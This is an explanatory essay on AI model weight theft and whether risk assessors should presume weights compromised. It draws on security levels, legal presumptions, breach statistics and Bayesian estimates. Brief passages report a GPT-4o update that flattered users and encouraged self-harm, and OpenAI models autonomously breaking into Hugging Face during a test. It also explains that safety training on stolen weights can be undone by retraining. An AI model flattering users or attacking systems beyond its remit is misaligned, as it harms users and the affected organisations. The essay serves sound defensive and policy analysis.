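# Presumed compromise or presumed protection as the default in AI risk assessment

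## What weight theft is and why it is hard to rule out

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large collection of weights and a structure called its architecture. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computers can run the model without the developer's consent, staff or training data.

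Most of a developer's spending goes into producing the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how to secure weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but this is a weak obstacle because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know, and RAND thought an attacker might work it out from the weights.

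### Closed and open models, and what a thief gains

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of how much access developers give outsiders to their models. Some models never leave the company. Others are available through an app, as the image generator Midjourney is, or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests, as Anthropic's Claude 4 is. These models are usually called closed, and outsiders never hold their weights. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Theft is a worry only for closed models, because there is no point in guarding a copy of weights that the developer has already published.

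Much of a closed model's safety comes from safeguards the developer runs around it. The developer filters requests and answers, and monitors for customers who seem to be planning something harmful. It can fix a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model if the flaw is bad enough. A stolen copy of the weights comes with none of these safeguards. The copy keeps the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that people with the weights can undo that by training the model further on harmful examples. No one can recall the copy, and its new owner, unlike a company, has no reputation, customers or regulator to think about.

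A stolen model therefore poses much the same risks as an open-weight one, though some differences lower the risk and others raise it. Theft gives the model to one group, at least at first, rather than to everyone. But a developer that plans to publish a model can prepare for it, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, while a developer that expects to keep its model closed may not have done so. Closed models are also more capable on average. At the end of 2025, the best of them led the best open-weight models by somewhat less than a year on prominent tests, so a thief would have gained a lead of some months over what was already free to download. The importance of that lead depends on what the model learned to do in those months.

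### Security levels and attacker classes

How hard it is to steal weights depends on who is trying. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees. It then estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each class can do everything the class below it can. Each also has a corresponding security level (SL), which a system reaches when it can likely stop attackers of that class.

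| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
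| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence services, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Operations with dedicated teams and tailored research, which even the most advanced states mount infrequently |

Under this definition, protection is only "likely." RAND's feasibility scores give the chance that a single operation succeeds, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher if many attackers of the same class try. Each level also leaves out more capable attackers, such as dishonest employees at SL2 and foreign intelligence services at SL3.

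Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would have. At SL2 a company keeps the weights on servers and off people's laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3 staff can reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team regularly tries to break in. At SL4 the storage is isolated and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. RAND offered these lists as advice, not as a pass-or-fail standard, and called deciding which real systems meet which level "challenging and even controversial". Its experts also agreed much less about what states can do than about what ordinary criminals can do. So two competent people can disagree about a company's level, and they are most likely to disagree about the strongest attackers.

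### Where developers stand

Some time after Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, AI Lab Watch, a site critical of the companies' safety efforts, compared the security levels with the companies' frontier safety policies, the published documents that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's standard for its "High" category seemed to the site like SL2 or slightly better, though OpenAI had not specified which attackers it meant to stop. Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on the model's abilities, with the highest for when humans have more or less dropped out of AI research.

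Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 standard, which aims to stop most attackers. The standard excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, around ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and insiders who can request access to the systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objected to the last exclusion, arguing that many outsiders can hack an insider. If so, a company that is vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The objection seems right, but its force depends on how many insiders the exclusion covers and how well the company guards their accounts, neither of which is public.

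This is one critic's reading of plans, and a company's real defences may be better or worse than its documents suggest. Later assessments are broader and do not rate companies one by one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described security as uneven across the industry: some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, others had made no public commitment, and research indicated that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with experts, says that the companies face threats from nation-states that no single company can deal with alone. Several of those researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that they could profit from their own recommendations.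 But RAND had made a similar point about states two years earlier, so that point does not depend on them. None of these assessments describes any developer as currently protected against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### The public record

Weak defences do not prove that anyone has breached them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of model weight theft as of December 2025, but they noted other break-ins at leading companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

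This is a little at odds with RAND's 2024 statement that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irretrievably. One was a Meta language model, leaked in March 2023, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. The difference may be one of wording, since a leak need not involve a break-in. In both cases the weights became public. If the people who held those copies had kept them private, there might well be no record of a leak in 2023 or 2024 either.

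In the autumn of 2026 a case closer to theft came to light at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other firms and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October the company discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 24 October an intruder got in again through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 9 November Fireworks said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that "incomplete models"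 meant incomplete model weights. Investigators attributed the first intrusion to a criminal group that was after money.

How much this changes the record is debatable. The models were unfinished and belonged to a hosting company's customers, and press accounts do not list any leading developer's flagship model among the losses. It is also not quite clear whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them. Still, the company has acknowledged that outsiders gained unauthorized access to weights.

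A customer who read only the October notice would have concluded that its models were safe. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first intrusion, and if that is correct, the October notice missed them. If the damage instead came with the second intrusion, the notice was accurate but went out of date within weeks. The November account may not be final either, since *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the investigation is continuing and may find more.

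### Why a skilled thief may leave no trace

Fireworks noticed its intruders, but a more skilled thief might go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer's own systems read the weights constantly to serve customers, and an intruder with a valid login can look much like a legitimate user. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays an account from Uber, one of the companies caught up in the breach, that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence records without triggering Uber's alerts. State services are more practised at avoiding notice than criminals. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state also has good reason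 to keep a stolen model to itself, and outsiders would see little sign of a model running on private machines. On the other hand, a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to monitor or block than copying a password or a design document. This helps only if the developer monitors what leaves its network and the intruder has not interfered with the monitoring.

### The question for a risk assessment

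Suppose a developer is about to release a closed model that, without its safeguards, could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their testing could not rule this out. The developer reports no breach. An outside expert who knows something of its defences thinks they would hold against criminals but doubts they would hold against a foreign intelligence service. By the end of the week, the developer must finish a risk assessment that covers what people outside the company could do with the model.

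The developer and the expert may both be right. The developer's report is about whether the weights have been stolen, meaning that an unauthorised party has obtained a copy, while the expert's doubt is about whether they are exposed, meaning that an attacker of some stated class could take them with reasonable effort. Weights can be exposed for years without anyone stealing them. The developer cannot easily settle the matter by being more open about its security. AI Lab Watch remarks that a company cannot simply choose to demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, and a detailed public account of the defences would help attackers.

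The assessor must still assess the risk without knowing whether the weights have been stolen. If only the developer holds them, the assessor can take into account the filters, the monitoring and the developer's power to withdraw the model, and may rate the risk as low. If a foreign service may also have a copy, those safeguards don't restrict that service or anyone it shares the copy with, so the assessor must consider what the model can do without them. Since the evidence won't settle which case applies before the assessment is due, the assessor needs a default. Under presumed protection, the weights count as protected until there is evidence of a breach, so the developer's report that it knows of none is enough. Presumed compromise treats the weights as exposed until the developer shows that its security holds, which the same report doesn't do.

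## What it means to presume compromise

Presumed compromise and presumed protection are rules for what an assessor should assume while the evidence is incomplete. Courts also have to reach verdicts when the facts are unclear, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to weight security.

### Presumptions, rebuttable and conclusive

Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 301 Definitions* (1980), a presumption is a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires a court to make once someone has established another fact. Under the presumption of death, for example, a court must treat a person who has been missing without explanation for a set number of years as dead until someone proves otherwise. Bodlović, who studies presumptions in argument, notes that the main purpose is practical, to let heirs divide the estate even though nobody knows whether the person is alive.

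A presumption differs from an inference, which a court may draw but need not, and from a conclusive presumption, which a court must accept however strong the evidence against it. According to the official commentary on Hawaii's rule, conclusive presumptions resemble substantive legal rules, because the truth of the assumed fact no longer matters.

Presumed compromise is a rebuttable presumption. A conclusive presumption would count weights as exposed whatever their developer could show. Developers would in effect have to assess every closed model as if they had published it, and there would be no point in arguing that a particular company's security was good enough. A rebuttable presumption can have the same effect if developers can't provide the required proof. Copying leaves the original intact, so hardly any developer could prove that nobody has ever copied its weights. A developer has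 a better chance of showing that its defences would stop a stated attacker class, because an inspector can examine them. This is a good reason to frame the default in terms of exposure rather than theft.

In Hawaii's scheme, the presumption of innocence is not strictly a presumption, because it applies from the start of a trial without anyone establishing anything first. Presumed compromise works the same way if it covers every developer of a dangerous model. A narrower version might apply only to developers that had refused an outside assessment, which would give them one more way to defeat it. *Presumptions in argument* (Godden, 2011) lists four ways to defeat a presumption: deny the fact that triggers it, attack the rule itself, argue that the rule does not fit the case, or rebut the presumed claim directly. The first is unavailable when no fact triggers the presumption.

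### Who must prove what, and how well

Evidence law distinguishes two duties that people often confuse. The burden of producing evidence requires a party to bring enough evidence to keep a question open. The burden of proof requires a party to persuade, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence does not settle the matter.

Under the California Evidence Code (2009), a rebuttable presumption shifts either the burden of producing evidence or the burden of proof. A presumption that shifts only the burden of producing evidence is easily removed. Under *Evidence Code section 604* (1965), the court assumes the presumed fact until someone introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding, then weighs the evidence without regard to the presumption. If presumed compromise worked this way, it might end as soon as a developer submitted a self-assessment judging that its security meets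 a stated standard. If the presumption shifts the burden of proof, the assessor weighs the self-assessment with all the other evidence, and the developer still loses if doubt remains. Presumed compromise shifts the burden of proof because it requires the developer to show that its security holds.

Godden thinks presumptions in ordinary argument should be easy to rebut, because nobody has established the presumed claim. This is a fair objection to presumed compromise, but legislators make some presumptions harder to rebut. California law presumes that whoever holds the legal title to a property also owns the full benefit of it, and under the California Evidence Code (2009) only "clear and convincing proof" can rebut this.

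The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes three standards used in American courts. Most civil cases use the balance of probabilities, which on one reading means a probability above 0.5. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts refuse to put a number on this, though writers often assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard somewhere between these two.

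The standard of proof can decide a case. Suppose two assessors both presume compromise and agree that a developer's defences have a 70% chance of stopping a criminal syndicate. The one who applies the balance of probabilities will lift the presumption for criminal syndicates, while the one who requires clear and convincing evidence will probably keep it. The right standard depends on the consequences of wrongly lifting the presumption and of wrongly keeping it.

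### Acting on a claim without believing it

Under California's *Evidence Code section 600* (1965), "A presumption is not evidence." An assessor who presumes compromise is therefore not accusing the developer of losing its weights, and has no new reason to think that it did. Similarly, Godden quotes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who held that a presumption rule lets people treat a claim as true to reach a decision but "neither requires nor entitles one to believe" it.

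The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Cohen's distinction between believing something, which people cannot do at will, and accepting it, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context. Suppose a juror thinks there is an 80% chance that the defendant is guilty, and takes proof beyond reasonable doubt to mean at least 90%. The juror must vote to acquit, and so accepts for the purposes of the trial that the defendant is not guilty, while thinking this is probably false.

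In Bodlović's main example, Anne is about to leave home, the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, and she has no time to find out more. Carrying an umbrella unnecessarily would be a slight nuisance, but getting soaked might make her ill, so she acts as if it will rain. The assessor weighing a developer's report against an expert's doubts is in much the same position and must decide now without sufficient evidence either way.

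Bodlović argues, though, that if Anne had good reason to think rain unlikely, she should expect a dry day and leave the umbrella at home. An assessor can still presume compromise while thinking theft unlikely, because the presumption is about exposure. It is consistent to think that a foreign intelligence service could take the weights and to doubt that it has. "Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. An assessor who puts the chance of theft at one in ten is far from having proof that the developer's security holds.

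Discrediting the other side's evidence is not always enough to overturn the presumption either. Bodlović imagines that Anne's companion discovers the forecast was an April Fool's joke that gave a 50% chance of rain everywhere in the world. If Anne has no other reason to expect rain or sunshine, she still does not know whether it will rain and should still take the umbrella. Similarly, a developer might show that the expert's doubts rest on an outdated description of its network. The assessor would then have less reason to think the defences weak, but should still presume compromise until the developer gives a reason to think them strong.

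### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a model's weights "compromised" might mean that they are exposed, that they are probably stolen, that they are stolen, or that everyone should plan as if they were stolen. The first three are claims about the state of the defences, the likelihood of theft, and whether theft has happened. The last is an instruction, which can be sensible even if all three claims are false.

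An assessor who presumes compromise treats model weights as stolen once they have been exposed, without claiming that they were stolen or that theft is likely. The assessor often cannot tell whether anyone has taken exposed weights, and so plans for the worse case.

| Case | Exposed? | Probably stolen? | Stolen? | Plan as if stolen, under presumed compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with weak security that nobody has attacked | Yes | Not on this evidence | No | Yes |
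| A strong lab with one bribed employee | Yes, if that employee alone can copy the weights | Depends on what the bribe was for | Perhaps | Yes, once the bribe comes to light |
| A lab that lost its logs for a month | Not because of the logs | Little changed, unless someone deleted them on purpose | Unknown | Yes, if the developer's case relied on the logs |

Presumed compromise is most awkward when a lab has weak security but its weights have not been stolen. The assessor cannot know that no theft has happened, though, and even if they could, the assessment also has to cover the months in which the model will be in use, when the weights will be just as easy to take. An excerpt published as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* (2000) suggests a more general answer. Ullmann-Margalit argues that to defend a presumption is to defend the belief that following it will give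 better results in the long run than following its opposite. On that view, one case in which the presumption is wrong does not refute it, though many such cases would.

The case of the bribed employee is difficult because it depends on what counts as "strong". The bribe alone exposes the weights only if one person can copy them, but then they are exposed to every attacker who can afford to pay that person, however good the firewalls are. If an assessor had examined this lab before anyone knew of the bribe, found the evidence convincing and lifted the presumption, they would have applied the rule correctly and reached the wrong answer. Assessors should therefore be ready to reinstate the presumption when new facts emerge. Discovering the bribe would also give them a specific reason to suspect theft, which the presumption alone never does.

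The effect of the default is clearest when a developer has lost a month of security logs. The loss does not weaken the defences, and it is little evidence of theft unless someone deleted the logs deliberately. Under presumed protection, the assessment stays the same because there is still no evidence of a breach, and a developer with no records may even fare better than one whose records contain something odd. Under presumed compromise, the missing logs count against the developer because it can no longer account for that month. Good records afterwards do not fill the gap, since any copy taken during the month would still exist. Other evidence might fill it, such as hardware limits on outgoing data too tight for a file of several terabytes to leave in a month.

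### "Assume breach" in security engineering

Security engineers have a principle with a very similar name, "assume breach". It belongs to zero trust, an approach to network design that does not assume everything inside a company's network is safe. Microsoft's *Zero Trust Deployment introduction* describes a system that checks each request as though it came from a network outside the company's control. For assuming breach, Microsoft's guidance recommends dividing up access so that an intruder can do only limited damage, checking that encryption is end to end, and using analytics to detect threats. The US standards agency NIST gives similar advice. Rose's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes the approach as protecting individual resources, such as accounts and services, instead of network segments.

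Zero trust assumes that an intruder is on the network and aims to keep the weights safe even then. Presumed compromise assumes that the defences around the weights themselves would fail. A developer that follows zero trust well is therefore gathering some of the evidence it would need to rebut presumed compromise.

The engineering principle also has no burden or standard of proof. A good engineer keeps designing as if a breach has occurred, however strong the evidence that the defences work. The principle creates no duty to outsiders either. For example, the practices in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* are voluntary. A developer that advertises an "assume breach" approach is describing how it builds its network, without conceding that its weights are exposed or agreeing to prove that they are not.

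### Estimating a probability instead

An assessor could try to avoid a default by estimating the probability, p, that someone outside the company holds the weights. If A is the expected harm while only the developer has them, and B is the expected harm once an outsider does, then the overall expected harm is (1 − p) × A + p × B. In this formula, presumed protection sets p to 0, and presumed compromise sets it to 1 unless the developer has shown that its security holds.

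An estimate has the advantages that it can use all the evidence and that it gives a developer some credit for a small improvement in security. Bodlović considers a similar objection to the umbrella example, that the chance of rain and Anne's preferences explain her decision without any mention of a presumption. Bodlović concedes that presumptions may reduce to such things, but replies that the word "presumably" still captures how tentative her commitment is. That may be a reason to keep the word, but it doesn't show that Anne needed a default. Perhaps she didn't, since she and her companion accept the same forecast.

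Developers and their critics have no forecast of weight theft that both accept, for a reason more basic than a shortage of data. Lawyers call it the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a bus that runs someone down in the dark, in a town where one company owns 75% of the buses. The chance that the bus belonged to that company is not necessarily 75%, because the company's share might be quite different among buses on that street or buses running at that hour, and any choice of group is open to challenge.

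The same applies to model weights. A developer might compare itself with other leading AI companies, none of which has publicly confirmed a theft by intruders. A critic might compare it with organisations that national intelligence services have made priority targets, or with all the companies that store weights, which now include Fireworks AI. These comparisons would produce very different figures.

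Suppose that A is 1 unit of harm and B is 20, and that the developer estimates p at 2% while its critic estimates it at 30%. The expected harm is then 1.38 units using the developer's estimate and 6.7 using the critic's, almost five times as much. If neither can persuade the other, the assessor needs a rule for whose estimate to use. Using the developer's estimate until the critic disproves it is a milder form of presumed protection, while using the critic's until the developer disproves it is a milder form of presumed compromise.

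Averaging the two figures is also a rule for cases that the evidence does not settle, and it favors whoever names the more extreme number. Reporting the whole range leaves the choice to whoever decides about the release. An impartial assessor's estimate would avoid the problem as long as both sides accepted the assessor's judgment. Estimates are still worth making, because the assessment does not need a default if the expected harm is acceptable at every value of p that anyone seriously proposes.

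### What changes in the risk assessment

Under presumed compromise, an assessor assumes that filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw the model give no protection against anyone who might have a copy. These safeguards count as before for ordinary customers, who use the model through the developer's service.

A thief escapes all three as easily as the users of an open-weight model do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of the ability to withdraw a model with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

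Presuming compromise also means giving little credit to the model's training to refuse harmful requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues think developers can at best hope to make undoing them laborious.

An assessor who presumes compromise may still give credit for keeping harmful knowledge out of a model. The institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering harmful material out of the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added later. However, Casper and colleagues cite research in which one form of filtering had no effect on gpt-oss, and they conclude that filtering works better when it covers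 a whole field of science than when it covers a niche topic. The assessor should therefore test what a filtered model can do instead of assuming that the filtering worked.

Casper and colleagues call the necessary tests model tampering evaluations. As a thief would, the testers switch off the external safeguards and retrain the model on harmful examples, then measure how much help it gives. The UK institute recommends tests of this kind before any open-weight release, and the developer of a closed model can run them too because it has the weights. The results depend on the testers' skill and computing power, since a state laboratory could get more out of a stolen model than a criminal gang could. The testers' skill and computing power should therefore match those of the attacker class that the assessor presumes could have a copy.

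The attacker class also determines who the assessor has to worry about. In the earlier example, the expert trusted the developer's defences against criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service. If the developer can prove that its defences hold against criminals, the assessor presumes compromise only by the foreign service and need not assume that anyone who wants the model has it. The remaining risk is that the foreign service uses the model itself, passes it on, or fails to guard it. This is a narrower risk than open release and should normally get a lower rating.

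If the tampered model gives no serious help, the presumption does not change the decision. If the model does give serious help, cancelling the release is not enough, because a thief may already have taken the weights from the developer's servers. Cancelling would still keep the model from customers who might get round its filters, and might attract fewer new thieves. But the decisions that most affect the risk from theft come earlier, when the developer chooses what to leave out of the training data and how well to guard the weights from the moment they exist.

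## What the absence of a known breach proves

The main argument for presumed protection is that no theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known, although many people have had a reason to steal them. If the weights were easy to steal, the argument goes, someone would have done so by now and the public would have heard about it.

If thefts sometimes come to light, hearing of none makes theft at least a little less likely. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a claim about probability. How much less likely theft becomes depends on how likely the silence would have been if a theft had happened. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an experimental paper on how people learn from things that fail to happen, starts from the same principle that the less expected an absence is, the more it should count.

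### From silence to a probability

Let p be the probability that someone has stolen a developer's weights, estimated before considering whether the developer has noticed anything. Let d be the probability that the developer would notice a theft if there had been one.

If p is 10%, thieves have copied the weights of 100 out of 1,000 developers in this position. If d is 30%, 30 of those 100 victims notice and 70 do not. Those 70 and the 900 who lost nothing can all truthfully report that they know of no theft, so 70 of these 970 developers, or 7.2%, are victims. If d is 90%, only 10 victims are unaware, and they make up 1.1% of the 910 developers who know of no theft.

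In general, a share p(1 − d) of developers are victims who have noticed nothing, and a share 1 − p are not victims. Together they make up 1 − pd, so:

probability of theft given silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or d for AI developers. If d is 0, the absence of a known breach leaves the probability of theft at p. Presumed protection sets that probability to zero, which the formula gives only if the developer would notice every theft or if theft was impossible.

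Silence also does little to settle a dispute about p. Suppose the developer from the earlier example put p at 2% and its critic put it at 30%, both before taking the silence into account. If d is 30%, the developer's estimate falls to 1.4% and the critic's to 23%. If d is 90%, they fall to 0.2% and 4.1%. In that second case, the critic has much less to worry about but still thinks theft is about twenty times as likely as the developer does.

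The formula assumes that a developer never reports a theft when nothing was stolen. Veterinary scientists likewise assume there are no false positives when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that this assumption is reasonable where someone follows up every positive test until it is confirmed or ruled out. Developers presumably investigate alarms too, though they may not always reach a firm answer. If 10% of the developers that had lost nothing wrongly believed they had been robbed, the 7.2% would become 8.0%, so the simplification matters less than the choice of d.

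### When the alarm itself is broken

Search teams use a more general version of this formula that handles many possible locations instead of two possibilities. When a search finds nothing, each location becomes less likely in proportion to the chance that the search would have found the object there. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes its use in the search for an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009.

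The plane's two flight recorders carried beacons that should have sent sound signals under water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues later estimated that the ships would have had a 77% chance of detecting a beacon within range, even allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed one or both. The silence therefore greatly lowered the estimated probability that the wreckage was in the area the ships had covered, but it was there. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, connected it to a fully charged battery and got no signal. When Stone and colleagues reran the calculation on the assumption that both beacons had failed, the true location was among the likelier ones.

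Stone and colleagues capped their estimate of d for the listening equipment at 90%, because figures from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in past searches. A developer estimating its own chance of noticing a theft is in the operator's position. It knows how its monitoring should work but may not know that an intruder has switched part of it off.

### What outsiders would hear

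An outsider learns less from silence than the developer does, because the public hears of a theft only if the developer notices and discloses it. The outsider's formula therefore uses d × r in place of d, where r is the chance that a developer discloses a theft it has noticed. With p still at 10% and r at 50%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the developer notices a theft | Probability of theft, for a developer that has noticed nothing | Probability of theft, for an outsider who has heard nothing |
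|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

An assessor who can ask the developer in confidence whether it knows of a breach, and trust the answer, can use the middle column instead of the right-hand one. For a developer with good detection, the figure falls sharply, from 5.8% to 1.1%. For a developer with poor detection, it falls only slightly, because even an honest developer can't report a breach it didn't notice.

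Nobody knows r either, but there are reasons to doubt that it is close to 100%. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". All three laws define the term by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. A theft of weights that has not yet caused harm seems to fit none of them. Arnold and Llerena want theft to be reportable even without harm, and they expect most incidents to go unreported under the present rules.

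Companies sometimes disclose incidents without a clear duty to. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a serious break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena think it unclear whether the state laws required OpenAI to say anything. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed its role if Hugging Face had not gone public first. When a developer's weights are stolen, the developer is itself the victim, so there is no separate victim to go public first.

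Governments may know of thefts that developers do not, because AI companies, as Bengio and colleagues point out, lack governments' access to classified intelligence. A government that learned of a theft this way might warn the developer privately or, to protect its source, tell nobody. RAND's interviews about unpublicised state attacks also suggest that r is low for the thieves who matter most.

### How often victims notice

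The best available figures on detection come from firms that investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. The median time from intrusion to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases it was 122 days.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals need the victim to know, victims first learned of the breach from the attackers 44% of the time.

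The 52% is not an estimate of d, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody found. If half of all intrusions go undiscovered, victims find 26% of the total themselves and learn of another 24% from someone else. The true undiscovered share could be much smaller or larger than half, and the investigations cannot reveal it. The median times have the same flaw, since an undiscovered intrusion has no discovery date to include.

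Even taken at face value, the espionage figure makes the absence of a known breach weak evidence that a model only a few weeks old has not been stolen, however good the developer's record on older models. A median of 122 days means that half of the spies Mandiant's clients caught had been inside for longer than that. Suppose a spy copies a model's weights on the day training ends and the developer releases the model two months later. At that pace, developers would have caught no more than half of such spies by the release date, even if they eventually caught them all.

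Finding an intruder is also easier than finding out what the intruder took. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy malware, lasted an average of 393 days, while companies typically keep their logs for 90. By the time a company finds such an intruder, the logs from the first ten months are usually gone. Some attackers also wipe logs. Mandiant warns that a company that cannot prove how far an intrusion went may have to assume, and disclose, the worst case, which is close to how presumed compromise treats missing logs.

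*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a Mandiant vice president's summary of the same findings, explains that spies go undetected for so long because they hide in devices such as routers, which usually cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Their malware can run in the device's memory, so it often leaves investigators little evidence that anyone was there.

AI developers may be better at detecting breaches than the average victim. Their weights are large files, which makes copying them easier to spot, and the leading companies can afford good security staff. But they also attract more skilled thieves, and Mandiant's figures do not separate them from other technology companies.

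### Thieves who need an audience and thieves who do not

The chance of discovering a theft also depends on what the thief wants. A criminal who demands a ransom must contact the developer. One who sells access to the model must find customers, and the developer can pose as a customer and test whether the model is its own. A thief who publishes the weights reveals the theft at once.

An intelligence service that wants the model for its hackers or weapons scientists can run a stolen copy on its own computers for a few dozen people, without sending any requests to the developer's systems. If a company used a stolen model to help train its next one, the public would see only the improvement, which the company could credit to its own researchers.

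By contrast, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, doesn't require stealing a file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies said six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities this way from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation takes a huge number of requests, usually through the developer's own service, where the developer can see them and has a record of what happened.

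The warning affects p in two ways. It suggests that some well-funded organisations want the capabilities of American models and will break the rules to get them, which makes theft more likely. It also suggests that they have a cheaper method that partly works, so they have less need to steal. A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy, though, so they probably still want the original.

A single value of d hides large differences between thieves in how likely they are to be detected. Suppose the 10% prior consists of a 5% chance of theft by criminals, which would come to light 80% of the time, and a 5% chance of theft by a foreign intelligence service, which would come to light 10% of the time. If no theft comes to light, the probability falls to 1.0% for criminals but only to 4.7% for the intelligence service. The intelligence service then accounts for over four-fifths of the remaining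 probability of theft.

The absence of a known breach is fairly good evidence that criminals do not have the weights, but very little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service has them. An assessor who decides whether to presume compromise separately for each class of attacker can use this difference, which matches the expert's opinion in the earlier example.

### What years of silence add

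Defenders of presumed protection can make a stronger case by citing several developers instead of one. Several have held valuable model weights for years, and none has reported a theft of its leading model. Even if each theft had only a small chance of becoming public, at least one of many thefts should have become public.

This is right, and a rough estimate is possible. Suppose an assessor thinks two scenarios equally likely. In one, each leading developer has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in any given year. In the other, the chance is 2%. Five developers over four years make 20 developer-years without a public case.

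If 30% of thefts are noticed and half of those are disclosed, 15% come to light. The chance of 20 years without a known theft is then 54% if theft is common and 94% if it is rare. After 20 such years, an assessor who gave a 50% probability to theft being common should lower it to 37%. If 45% of thefts come to light, the probability should fall to 15%. Someone who began by thinking that theft was common should also become less confident.

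However, the calculation treats each year as an independent test, and the years may share a weakness. Epidemiologists faced this problem with polio in Nigeria. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so the virus can spread undetected, and health officials have to decide how long they must go without finding a case before they can conclude that the virus is gone. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, used Nigeria's records to test a method for deciding this.

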